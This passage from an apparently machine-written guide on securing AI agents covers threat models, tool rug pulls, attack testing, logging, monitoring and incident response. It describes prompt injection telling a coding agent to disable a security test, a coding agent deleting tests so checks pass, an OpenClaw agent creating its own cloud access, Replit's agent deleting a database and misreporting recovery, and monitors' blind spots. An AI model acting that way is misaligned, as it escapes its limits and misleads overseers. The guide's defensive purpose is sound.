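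| Component review | The source and version of every part | An unknown publisher or a version that can change by itself | Tools that another company hosts |
| Secrets scan | Code, prompts, configuration files and saved memory | Any working credential | Old copies of files that still contain deleted keys |
| Policy tests | Calls that the gateway should allow or block | Any wrong decision | Routes around the gateway |
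| Attack tests | Hostile invoices and tool results, each run many times | A success rate that could exceed the threshold | Attackers who adapt |
| Staged release | The new version, its limits and a way back to the old one | A rollback that nobody has tried | Memory and tools that the rollback leaves unchanged |
| Renewed review | The differences from the approved version | A difference that nobody can explain | Changes by outside providers |

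The inventory comes first because a company can't review an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI recommends listing pilots in it as well as agents in production. Developers often connect MCP servers before the security team hears of them, according to *Cloud required DevSecOps. AI requires DevSecEng* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade publication CIO. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. An unlisted agent then stops working, which gives its developer a reason to register it.

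To build the threat model, OpenAI suggests tracing each untrusted input to the most serious effect it could have, then finding the independent control that limits that effect. In accounts payable, for example, an emailed invoice can lead to a payment, and the gateway's check of the bank account limits where the money can go. If the team can't name such a control for a path, it has a reason not to release the agent.

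A secrets scan needs to cover more than program code. The CIO piece recommends checking the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, because API keys often end up there. Scanners raise many false alarms. In *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), only 16 of a hand-checked sample of 42 automated findings of insecure secret handling were real. Someone has to examine each finding, and the company should cancel any working key instead of just deleting it from the file.

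Policy tests are the easiest part, because the gateway follows fixed rules and one run of each test is enough. For Harlow Paper's £4,180 order, the tests might include:

```
£4,180.00 to the account on file          allow
£4,180.00 to any other account            block
£4,180.01 to the account on file          block
the same valid payment sent twice         allow, then block
a payment request sent past the gateway   refuse
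```

The last test calls the payment system directly, using only the agent's credentials. Without it, a team could write a perfect policy and not notice that the agent can bypass it. The tests should also use a copy of the payment system to check whether money would have moved, because an agent may say it has cancelled a payment that is still scheduled.

### OWASP's risks and NIST's controls

Teams don't have to start a threat model from a blank page. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation best known for its list of web security risks, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the ten risks, which translate into questions about the accounts-payable agent:

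| OWASP risk | Question for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Could hidden text in an invoice redirect a payment? |
| 2. Tool misuse | Could the agent split one large payment into many small ones? |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Could a clerk use the agent to exceed their own rights? |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Could an update change what the vendor lookup tool does? |
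| 5. Unexpected code execution | Could an attachment get the agent to run a program? |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Could a saved note contain a false bank account? |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Could someone forge a message from the order-matching agent? |
| 8. Cascading failures | Could one false match cause a series of wrong payments? |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Could a persuasive summary lead a clerk to approve a bad payment? |
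| 10. Rogue agents | Could the agent sign up for a service nobody asked for? |

The launch post names an incident for six of the ten risks, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. It gives no figures on how often each risk occurs, so its order isn't a reliable ranking for a company's own agents. The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit database deletion under rogue agents, but it was just as much a privilege problem.

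OWASP's list describes what can go wrong, but a company still has to choose controls. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps by linking 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 existing frameworks. NIST is also working on the vocabulary for attacks on agents and their mitigations, and released a draft classification in November (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 18 December.

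NIST's more practical project is a set of control overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. In January, NIST (2026) planned five reports, with the last covering agents. It aimed to publish the first drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to complete the series in 2027.

The agent overlay does not exist yet. On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed uses. The most recent document on the page was an outline for predictive AI from January. The main change since then was a new name, adopted in October after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

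A company can start using NIST's approach now with the ordinary catalogue. The January outline already includes least privilege, a recorded baseline configuration, control over configuration changes, analysis of their impact and separate test environments. All of these apply to agents, but the outline contains little about tool calls because it covers predictive systems, which mostly produce forecasts and scores. NIST says organisations are not required to use the overlays, so waiting for the final version would not by itself help with compliance.

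### Bills of materials and version pinning

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. For an agent, the list also needs the model, the prompt and the tools. The accounts-payable agent's might look like this:

```
agent         ap-agent, release 14
owner         head of accounts payable
model         provider's fixed version of 2 November 2026
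harness       3.8.1
prompt        hash 91c4...
vendor tool   2.3.0, code hash 5e0a..., definition hash c77b...
policy        payments 22
permissions   role set 6
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the prompt would produce a different hash, so software can check whether the running agent matches the approved one. The list can't show that the agent's parts are safe, because it only records what they are.

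Version pinning means telling the software to use one exact version of a component instead of the newest, which gives the company time to test updates. For packages, the company should pin the hash as well as the version number, in case someone replaces the file. Model providers often offer both a fixed version and a name that always leads to the latest model. The fixed version is better for an agent that pays invoices, but providers may change the safeguards around a model without changing its version. They also eventually retire old models, so the company will still have to update at some point.

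Hosted tools are harder to pin to one version because the outside company running the MCP server can replace the code at any time. The customer can check for changes only by comparing the descriptions and results the server returns. For a tool that handles bank details, running a reviewed copy on the customer's own servers is safer.

### The malicious email server

In September 2025, the security company Koi found what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project on GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

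The early versions worked as advertised, and Koi says developers recommended the package to one another. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that release to 17 September. By 26 September, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it installed.

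The number of victims is unknown. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This estimate treats each download as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total, which is hard to reconcile with a sustained 1,500 a week. Koi sells a product that detects such changes, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger.

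The case is still useful for judging which checks work. Checking the package's publisher against the official project could have raised doubts from the start. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have received the malicious line only after choosing to update, and a reviewer comparing the old and new versions would have had just one new line to read.

Several other checks would probably have failed. Koi says nothing else changed in 1.0.16, so an alert on changed tool descriptions would not have fired. An outbound allowlist would have allowed the copies because they went through the same email service as the originals. Attack tests on the model would have found nothing because the model was behaving correctly. A better test would send an email through the tool to a test server and check the complete list of recipients.

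The accounts-payable agent can only save drafts, so a malicious mail tool couldn't use the agent's permissions to send copies of invoices. The tool could still read every invoice that passed through it.

### When an approved tool changes

The tools agents use change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions of the MCP servers it followed. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name.

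Most of these changes were probably innocent, such as a clearer description or a new hosting company, but a malicious change would look much the same. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server gains users' trust and later turns harmful. *MCP-38* (2026) counts both rewritten descriptions and redirected servers as rug pulls. A company can't rely on the registry to reveal such changes because it keeps no record of tool definitions, according to Kraishan.

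Even a small change made without malicious intent can give an agent more authority. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands. The old tool accepted a command and a time limit, and the new one also let the agent choose the command interpreter. Every old call still worked, so a normal compatibility test would have passed, but a security rule written for one interpreter might not have covered another.

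One study surveyed eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. It found none that asked for approval again when a tool began accepting more inputs, though it could not determine this for two. The study also compared 604 releases of 39 servers. In 580 cases a tool's list of inputs had changed without breaking old calls, and 412 of those changes allowed something new. At least 76 gave the agent control over something important, such as where data went.

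A company could use any of several rules for when to ask a person to approve a tool again. On the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, they would have produced these results:

| Ask again when | Requests for approval | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old calls would stop working | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that allow something new |
| The inputs allow something new | 645 | New descriptions and new code |
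| The list of inputs changes in any way | 1,197 | New descriptions and new code |
| The inputs or the description change | 2,004 | New code |

The strictest rule produced about 3.5 requests per new release. That is acceptable for the accounts-payable agent, which has only five tools, because the rule catches every change to the text the model reads. An assistant with hundreds of tools might produce so many requests that people would approve them without looking, so the rule based on wider inputs makes more sense for it. No rule in the table would have caught postmark-mcp, so the company should also compare code hashes for any tool it runs itself.

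*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes another proposed defence, in which developers digitally sign each version of a tool's definition and users must authorise any functional change. This would stop an outsider from altering a tool unnoticed, but the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version himself. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of one registry, found that checking only the servers that have changed before misses changes on other servers. It recommends tying approval to a tool's exact content and periodically checking all servers.

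### Reading an attack test

An attack test gives a number, and the number is easy to misread. Suppose a company sends 300 hostile invoices to a test copy of the accounts-payable agent, and none causes a wrong payment. The true success rate might still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, the company can ask which rate would give only a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row:

```
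(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If no attack succeeds in testing, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. That gives about 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. For 300 attempts, one success raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and three successes raise it to 2.6%.

The calculation requires independent attempts. If the team wrote ten hostile invoices and ran each one 30 times, it would learn little about attacks other than those ten. In the worst case, where each invoice gives the same result every time, the test has only ten independent results and the upper bound is 26%. Repeated runs are still necessary because an attack may work only occasionally, but they can't replace a wider variety of attacks.

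The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Developers fix the weaknesses that a test set reveals, so the agent gradually gets better at that set. An attacker can invent a different attack, and needs to succeed only once. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and that models may behave differently during tests. A team can reduce these problems by keeping some attacks secret from the agent's developers, writing new ones for each release and hiding them in otherwise normal invoices. It should also keep every attack that has ever worked and rerun it after updates, to check that the weakness hasn't returned.

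However, no test set can be complete. In May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find such a prompt, and Vassilev thinks companies can make the search too expensive for most attackers. According to NIST, he recommends constant attack testing, regular updates and limits on the damage when an attack succeeds. The result matters most for defences that have to interpret language, and less for a gateway that only compares two account numbers.

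### Setting a threshold by blast radius

The acceptable success rate varies by agent. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advises its examiners that controls could be stricter where the consequences of failure are greater. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

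A company can turn this into a release threshold by deciding how much it is willing to lose in an average month:

```
highest acceptable success rate =
    acceptable monthly loss ÷ (attacks per month × loss per successful attack)
```

Suppose a company accepts an average loss of £50 a month and expects two hostile invoices a month. It tests the gateway and the model together, and counts an attack as successful only if the money would have left. If the agent can make payments of up to £500 on its own, the highest acceptable success rate is £50 ÷ (2 × £500), or 5%, and 59 independent attempts without a success would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If the company raises the limit to £10,000, the acceptable rate drops to 0.25% and it needs about 1,200 attempts.

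If a determined attacker made 200 attempts a month and each success cost the company £10,000, the threshold would be 0.0025%. To show that the agent met it, the company would need to run about 120,000 test attacks without one succeeding, and hardly anyone could write that many different attacks. With the £500 limit, it would need about 6,000, which is difficult but conceivable with automated tools. Beyond a certain point, it is easier to limit the losses an agent can cause than to prove that it will resist attacks. An agent whose possible losses have no cap shouldn't be approved on the basis of an attack test.

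The team should also record attacks that the model followed but the gateway blocked. These don't count against the threshold, but a sudden rise would mean that the agent was relying almost entirely on one control, the gateway.

### Releasing and changing the agent

The new version can first run beside the old one without permission to pay. Both process the same invoices, and clerks examine every invoice the two versions would have handled differently. The company can then give the new version a small share of the real invoices, under low caps, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. This catches ordinary mistakes well, but it is a weak test of resistance to attacks, because they are too rare for many to occur in a few weeks of normal work.

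Rolling back to an older version can itself cause harm. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) found that a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a code repository, specifying only its name, creates a private repository in version 1.4 and a public one in version 1.3. If an operator rolled the server back while an agent was working, a request the agent had prepared for the newer version could publish private code. The paper also found tools whose effects changed between versions but whose descriptions did not.

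A payment tool could have the same problem. Suppose the new version assumes that an amount without a currency is in the vendor's currency, while the old one assumes pounds. After a rollback, an invoice for €4,180 would become a payment of £4,180, and the gateway would allow it if it compared only the numbers. Requiring the agent to state the currency in every call would prevent this. A rollback should also include the agent's memory, since notes from the faulty version would otherwise remain.

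The security checks a company needs to repeat after changing an agent depend on what changed. A new model calls for rerunning all the attack tests, because the earlier results came from a different model. A new prompt also calls for all the tests, though the company can usually run a small sample first and stop if the results get worse. A new tool or permission calls for a new threat model, because it may be dangerous in combination with those the agent already has. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write after an update, and advises companies to keep the new action unavailable until its owner has reviewed it.

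Reviewing every edit this thoroughly would make people avoid the process. Correcting a spelling mistake in a draft reply doesn't require a test with 1,200 hostile invoices. But whether to skip a test should depend on what the component can affect, not on the size of the edit, because a one-line change was enough to make postmark-mcp malicious.

### Coding agents in build pipelines

A coding agent needs stricter controls than its own permissions might suggest, because it can change the software and tests that protect other systems. For example, an agent with access to a build pipeline, the automated system many companies use to test code and turn it into a finished release, might be able to weaken a check and then pass it.

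Suppose a coding agent maintains the payment gateway. A test fails because the gateway has blocked a legitimate payment to Harlow Paper's new bank account, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. The quickest fix is to remove the account check. If the agent also deletes the test for forged invoices, all the remaining tests will pass. The accounts-payable agent can then pay a forged invoice, even though its own model, prompt and permissions haven't changed.

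This could happen through an honest mistake or an attack. Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers, including bug reports and documentation for other people's software. In Anthropic's tests, persistent attackers did far better against these agents than the fixed benchmark suggested.

OpenAI describes a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains text instructing it to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it becomes part of the main code. The agent can't accept the change itself, and the repository's rules block the package and the weakened test. It could still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

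Security checks work only if the agent can't control the rules used to judge its work. The pipeline should take its tests and settings from a protected copy, not from the agent's proposed change. The part of the pipeline that runs the agent's code shouldn't hold the credentials for publishing a release, because any program that runs there could use them. Reviewers also need to see deleted tests and changed security settings first, since a long list of passed tests would hide them.

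Withholding credentials may not be enough if an agent can create new ones. The CIO piece describes an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw that lacked a key for Google's cloud service. The agent opened a browser, went to the service's control panel and set up its own access. A coding agent should therefore run without a browser that is logged in to an employee's accounts.

These rules slow down coding agents, which companies use largely for speed. A reasonable compromise is to let the agents release changes automatically to software that handles nothing sensitive, once the protected tests have passed. Changes to the gateway, the pipeline, the tests or any agent's permissions should wait for approval from a person who did not request them.

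## Logging, revocation and incident response

Some harmful actions will get past the tests, the gateway and the reviewers. The company then has to work out what the accounts-payable agent did, cut off its access and repair the damage, preferably before the next payment run. How quickly it can do this depends on what it logged and who is allowed to shut the agent down.

### What a log has to contain

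An investigator looking into a payment needs to know who authorised it, which agent made it, under what permission, and what it changed. For Harlow Paper's invoice, one record could answer all four:

```
time           5 December 2026, 10:01:12 UTC
task           T-5518, pay invoice HP-2291
requested by   owen@example.com
agent          spiffe://example.com/ap-agent, release 14
started by     Owen directly, no parent agent
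permission     payments:create, token 88f1, expires 10:05
inputs         email M-30417, order PO-7735, vendor record V-112
tool call      submit_payment, £4,180.00 to account ending 0417
decision       allowed by policy "payments 22", no approval needed
result         payment P-90233 scheduled for 7 December
changes        invoice HP-2291: open to scheduled
               order PO-7735, unpaid amount: £4,180.00 to £0.00
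previous       hash e41b...
```

The token supplies the names of Owen and the agent, the gateway supplies the decision, and the payment and purchasing systems supply the changes. The model wrote only the tool call. If the agent had used Owen's login, the record would name only Owen, a gap that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as common. Every system logs the task number, so an investigator can match the entries.

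If a company keeps only the model's replies, its record of this payment might be "I have paid Harlow Paper's invoice", which leaves out the account, the token, the permission and the gateway's decision. A reply can also be false, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work. Microsoft warns that a log of replies alone "looks present but is useless for forensics". Replies and reasoning are still worth keeping alongside the other records because they can help explain why an agent acted.

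In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a log omits a fact that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Suppose a company requires someone other than the requester to approve payments above £10,000. If the log records that a payment was approved but not who approved it, an auditor can't tell from the log whether any of those payments complied.

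The log should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, then approves it after the agent changes the text. An auditor who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or got around the rule.

Each sub-agent's work needs its own full record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) logs every task with its own identifier and that of the task that started it, so an investigator can follow the chain back to a person. *SARC* (2026) warns that if the parent logs only a summary of a sub-agent's work, nobody can later tell who acted for whom and with what authority.

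### Protecting the log from changes

An attacker who controls an agent has good reason to delete its records. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, someone with access can change an entry without anyone noticing. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no deletions. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. At the highest level, the logging system also signs the entries, and an outside auditor can verify them without relying on the company's systems.

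An attacker who can rewrite an entire unsigned chain of records can also recompute all its fingerprints. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore suggests anchoring the records in a separate public log or ledger. Even a copy of the latest fingerprint, kept where the attacker can't reach it, would expose the change.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records each action before carrying it out, so every action that passes through it has a record. If the action is a payment, the payment system has to add the result afterwards. If the result is missing, an investigator knows to check whether the payment went through. A thief who sends a stolen token straight to the payment system would leave no entry in this log, so the payment system needs its own log as well.

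Checking and logging an agent's calls doesn't have to slow it down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that checks each call and writes signed, hash-chained records, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

### Finding the actions that the gateway allowed

Somebody also has to examine the logs in time. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) discusses cases of agents hacking outside organisations, including an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian national healthcare database. Monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases.

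The simplest check is to compare an agent's actions with its assigned task. Every payment in the payment system should match one task in the harness's log, and that task should include reading an invoice and looking up an order and a vendor. A payment with no matching task suggests a stolen token. This comparison works well in accounts payable because the agent follows nearly the same steps for every invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

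Agents with more varied work need software that learns which sequences of actions are normal. *TrajAD* (2026) notes that existing checks usually examine single tool calls or the final answer, so they miss mistakes in the steps between. It found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise faulty sequences and that a specialised detector did better. *TraceAegis* (2025) also outperformed several general-purpose models by checking whether the stable parts of an agent's routine met set conditions.

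A hijacked agent can make its usual calls with its own valid token. With the forged Harlow invoice, only the account number would be unusual. Such attacks are harder to detect. In one test run in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), a detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both what the agent sent to its tools and what the tools returned, but just 37% of the 57 attacks that altered only what the agent sent.

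Few researchers have published both detection and false-alarm rates for agents. These are some of the results from 2026:

| Detector | Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's classifier | 80 tasks, such as managing files and calendars | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| The same type of classifier | Shorter sessions with subtler attacks | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Aegis | 48 selected attacks and 500 harmless calls | 100% | 1.2% |

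The first result may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style. Aegis missed none of the 48 attacks, but with so few, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. It also inspects each call before the call takes effect, whereas Zavrak's classifier gives a verdict only after the session ends. That would still be useful for the accounts-payable agent, whose payments wait until the next working day, but too late to stop an agent from emailing customer records to a stranger.

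### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile invoices and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, of which two are hostile:

```
hostile invoices      2 × 0.99     =  1.98 correct alarms
ordinary invoices     1,998 × 0.01 = 19.98 false alarms
share that are real   1.98 ÷ 21.96 = 9%
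```

About ten in eleven alarms are false. At the rates from Zavrak's first test, the company would get about 142 false alarms a month and fewer than two correct ones. At ten minutes per alarm, a clerk would spend 24 hours a month checking them and could easily start dismissing alarms without looking, as many people do with permission prompts.

A second check can filter out false alarms. If it dismisses 95% of them and keeps 95% of the real ones, the clerk sees about three alarms a month, two of them real. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes.

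OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a larger version of this approach. It uses probes of the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. TechSpot reported in August that OpenAI expected monitoring to use roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Few alarms may also mean that a detector is missing attacks. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI system analysed tens of millions of coding-agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests. Moderate false alarms were therefore rare, at most one per 10,000 runs. But SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitoring missed in real traffic.

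### The privacy cost of detailed logs

Detailed logs help detectors, but they also collect sensitive information in one place. A full log of the accounts-payable agent's work would contain vendors' bank details, private remarks in emails and perhaps a password that someone sent by mistake. Whoever stole Drift's tokens searched support records for passwords and similar secrets.

OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions while limiting the private content they store. The Harlow record does this by giving the email's number instead of its text. But leaving out the text can make attacks harder to detect. Zavrak's detector gave an attacked session a higher score than a normal one 92% of the time when it could read the contents of tool calls, and 64% of the time when it had only the tools' names, the length of their replies and similar data. Guessing would be right 50%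 of the time.

A company could let the detector read everything but delete its copies of the text after 30 days, and keep the structured records for as long as auditors need them. Staff would read the text only after an alarm or a complaint. But some frauds come to light months later, when investigators might no longer be able to see what the agent had read.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

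OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Shutting down the harness stops the agent from making calls, but a thief with a copy of the agent's token can still use it. Revoking the token blocks the thief, but the agent may continue with other credentials. Neither step cancels payments already queued for processing.

Revocation can also take time to have an effect. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The number of calls a thief can still make is the time left multiplied by the rate of calls:

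```
60 minutes left × 30 calls a minute = 1,800 calls
 5 minutes left × 30 calls a minute =   150 calls
```

The daily cap limits how much money those calls could move but not how many records they could read, so a thief with the longer-lived token could copy 1,800 vendor records instead of 150.

An access token's expiry time doesn't limit a thief who also has a refresh token, as in the Drift case. Reco, a security company, warns that refresh tokens and cached sessions can survive an incomplete revocation. The person revoking access should therefore test that each system rejects an old token.

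Slow decisions can do as much damage as long-lived tokens. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent making 30 calls a minute would make 1,800 calls before anyone stopped it. Carrying out a decision to stop can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, or after about 17 calls at the same rate. OpenAI designed the system to halt models if it fails, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

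Companies that rely on a provider to stop their agents should check what the service covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company's monitor for customers can stop some conversations automatically, only sends alerts about others, and doesn't cover requests through one of the company's older interfaces. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it. An alert marked as paused confirms that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent's work may still be running, so the customer has to check its own systems.

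### Responding to a stolen token

Suppose a thief copies a refresh token from the accounts-payable agent's server and discovers that the payment system accepts requests that bypass the gateway. At 2:10 on a Wednesday morning, the monitoring software finds six payments, worth £54,000 in total, that match no task. The money is due to leave at 4 p.m. on Thursday. The response could go like this:

| Step | What the responders do | How they check it |
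|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the agent and hold all its unsent payments | No new tasks start, and the payment run excludes the held payments |
| Revoke | Disable the agent's identity and cancel its access and refresh tokens | The payment system refuses an old token |
| Contain | Revoke the sub-agents' tokens and isolate the server | Every connected system refuses tokens that came from the agent |
| Repair | Cancel the six payments and reopen the invoices the thief used | Payments and invoices match the company's own records |
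| Learn | Close the route around the gateway and add a test for it | The test fails on the old system and passes on the new one |

In this case, halting the agent doesn't stop the thief, who isn't using it. But at 2:10 the responders don't yet know whether someone has stolen a token or the agent itself is misbehaving. A single control that stops the agent and revokes its authority would let them act without guessing which. They should also save the agent's memory and recent context before anyone restarts it, because these may show how the attack began.

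Containment takes longer when other agents and systems depend on the compromised one. The order-matching sub-agent has its own token, which remains valid after responders revoke its parent's. In the Drift case, investigators found the stolen email tokens eight days after the first mass revocation. The accounts-payable agent's log can speed up containment by showing which tokens were derived from the agent's own token and which other agents used its results.

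The containment step depends on the kind of incident. After a prompt injection, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises blocking the malicious document or email so that the agent can't retrieve it again. For tool misuse, one option it lists is limiting the agent to read-only tools. The accounts-payable agent could then keep matching invoices while clerks made the payments.

During repairs, the responders need to separate attempts that the company's controls blocked from changes that happened. OpenAI recommends judging an incident's severity by what changed, what is still active and which other agents may be exposed. Here, the company can cancel all six payments because the money hasn't left. If the thief also read vendors' bank details, the company can't undo that but can warn the vendors.

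### Drills and decisions at night

Microsoft recommends practising how to shut down an agent's identity, replace its credentials and reverse its actions. OpenAI suggests holding drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

In a drill for the accounts-payable agent, a tester could use a copied token to schedule £1 payments to an account the company owns. The most useful result is the time between the first false payment and the last call any system accepts from the tester, because it includes the delays in noticing the payments, deciding what to do and revoking access. A drill can also reveal simpler problems. For example, the only employee with permission to use the shutdown procedure may be absent.

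Someone must have the authority to act at 2:10 in the morning, when the head of accounts payable is probably asleep. A security employee on night duty could be allowed to stop the agent, revoke its tokens and hold its payments, but not to restart it or release the money. Stopping the agent by mistake would do little harm, since no payments leave before the afternoon and the invoices can wait. Restarting it too early could let the thief back in, so that decision can be left to someone who understands both the payments and the attack.

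If nobody is on duty, software can start the response. OpenAI would limit automated responses to narrow containment measures that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Payments that match no task are a good trigger for an automatic hold because they should almost never occur in normal work. The detector that raised 20 false alarms a month would be a poor trigger for shutting down the whole agent, but it could hold each suspicious payment until a clerk arrives in the morning.

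## Who is responsible for agent security in an organisation

A security employee can stop an accounts-payable agent in the middle of the night only if someone has already given them that authority. Many companies haven't settled such questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. It found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it regularly tested.

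### Decisions that fall between departments

Someone has to decide whether to use an agent, which permissions to grant it, whether to accept the remaining risk and when to stop it, and someone has to answer for any harm. These decisions are hard to assign because no department has all the knowledge they require.

The finance department using an accounts-payable agent knows how much a late payment costs, but may not know what the agent's access token allows it to do. Engineers understand the agent's harness, and the identity team can issue and revoke accounts, but neither group can judge whether the agent needs to edit vendor records. The people who manage the vendor database know which fields are sensitive. The security department knows how attackers work, but may not hear about the agent until finance has started using it.

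Suppose finance wants the agent to correct misspelt vendor names. An engineer adds a tool for this, and the identity team grants edit access because finance requested it. The narrowest permission the database offers also allows edits to bank details. Everyone acted reasonably, but the agent can now change where payments go, which nobody decided to allow.

*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). IANS says that organisations often deployed AI first and left security teams responsible for decisions those teams hadn't made. Two thirds of the organisations had a separate AI policy, but only 21% kept an inventory of non-human identities, the accounts that agents and other software use. Only 14% included those accounts in access reviews, so most had no routine check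 on whether an agent still needed its access.

Companies are most likely to skip the decision to accept the remaining risk, because a system can run without it. The release threshold for the accounts-payable agent depended on an acceptable average loss of £50 a month. An engineer can calculate the threshold from that figure but has no authority to set the figure. Jeff Brown, who advises IANS's clients, calls the lack of a defined risk appetite "the single most common governance gap we see". In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 31% of CISOs felt fully aligned with their executives and board on acceptable AI risk, and only 12% did in the United States. Okta sells identity software, but the result fits Brown's account.

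Deloitte argues that no single function can manage all of AI's security risks, but that accountability should still be clear when responsibility is shared. Companies can arrange this in several ways.

### The existing security department

The Five Eyes agencies argue for using existing security frameworks because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other software. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the distinction between AI and non-AI risks increasingly disappears as companies put AI into more of their processes. A security department already has the people on call, access to logs and authority to disable accounts that a company needs if someone steals its accounts-payable agent's token.

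The advice is more about which frameworks to use than which team is in charge. A specialist AI team could follow it too, as long as the team used the company's normal processes for access, monitoring and incidents. The agencies also tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, but let each organisation choose the owner.

A security department's main weakness is that it doesn't run the business process. It can tell finance that the agent could send £10,000 to the wrong vendor, but it can't judge whether faster payments are worth that risk. If it is blamed for losses but gets no credit for savings, it has a strong incentive to refuse requests for agents, and employees may then use them without telling it.

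The team responsible for agent security may also get no extra budget for it. BriefGlance's *AI Security Gaps Widen as Adoption Outpaces Controls, Pentera Survey Finds* reports that 78% of surveyed CISOs funded AI security from existing budgets and 1% had a dedicated one. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits if companies decide they are spending too little.

### A joint engineering and security team

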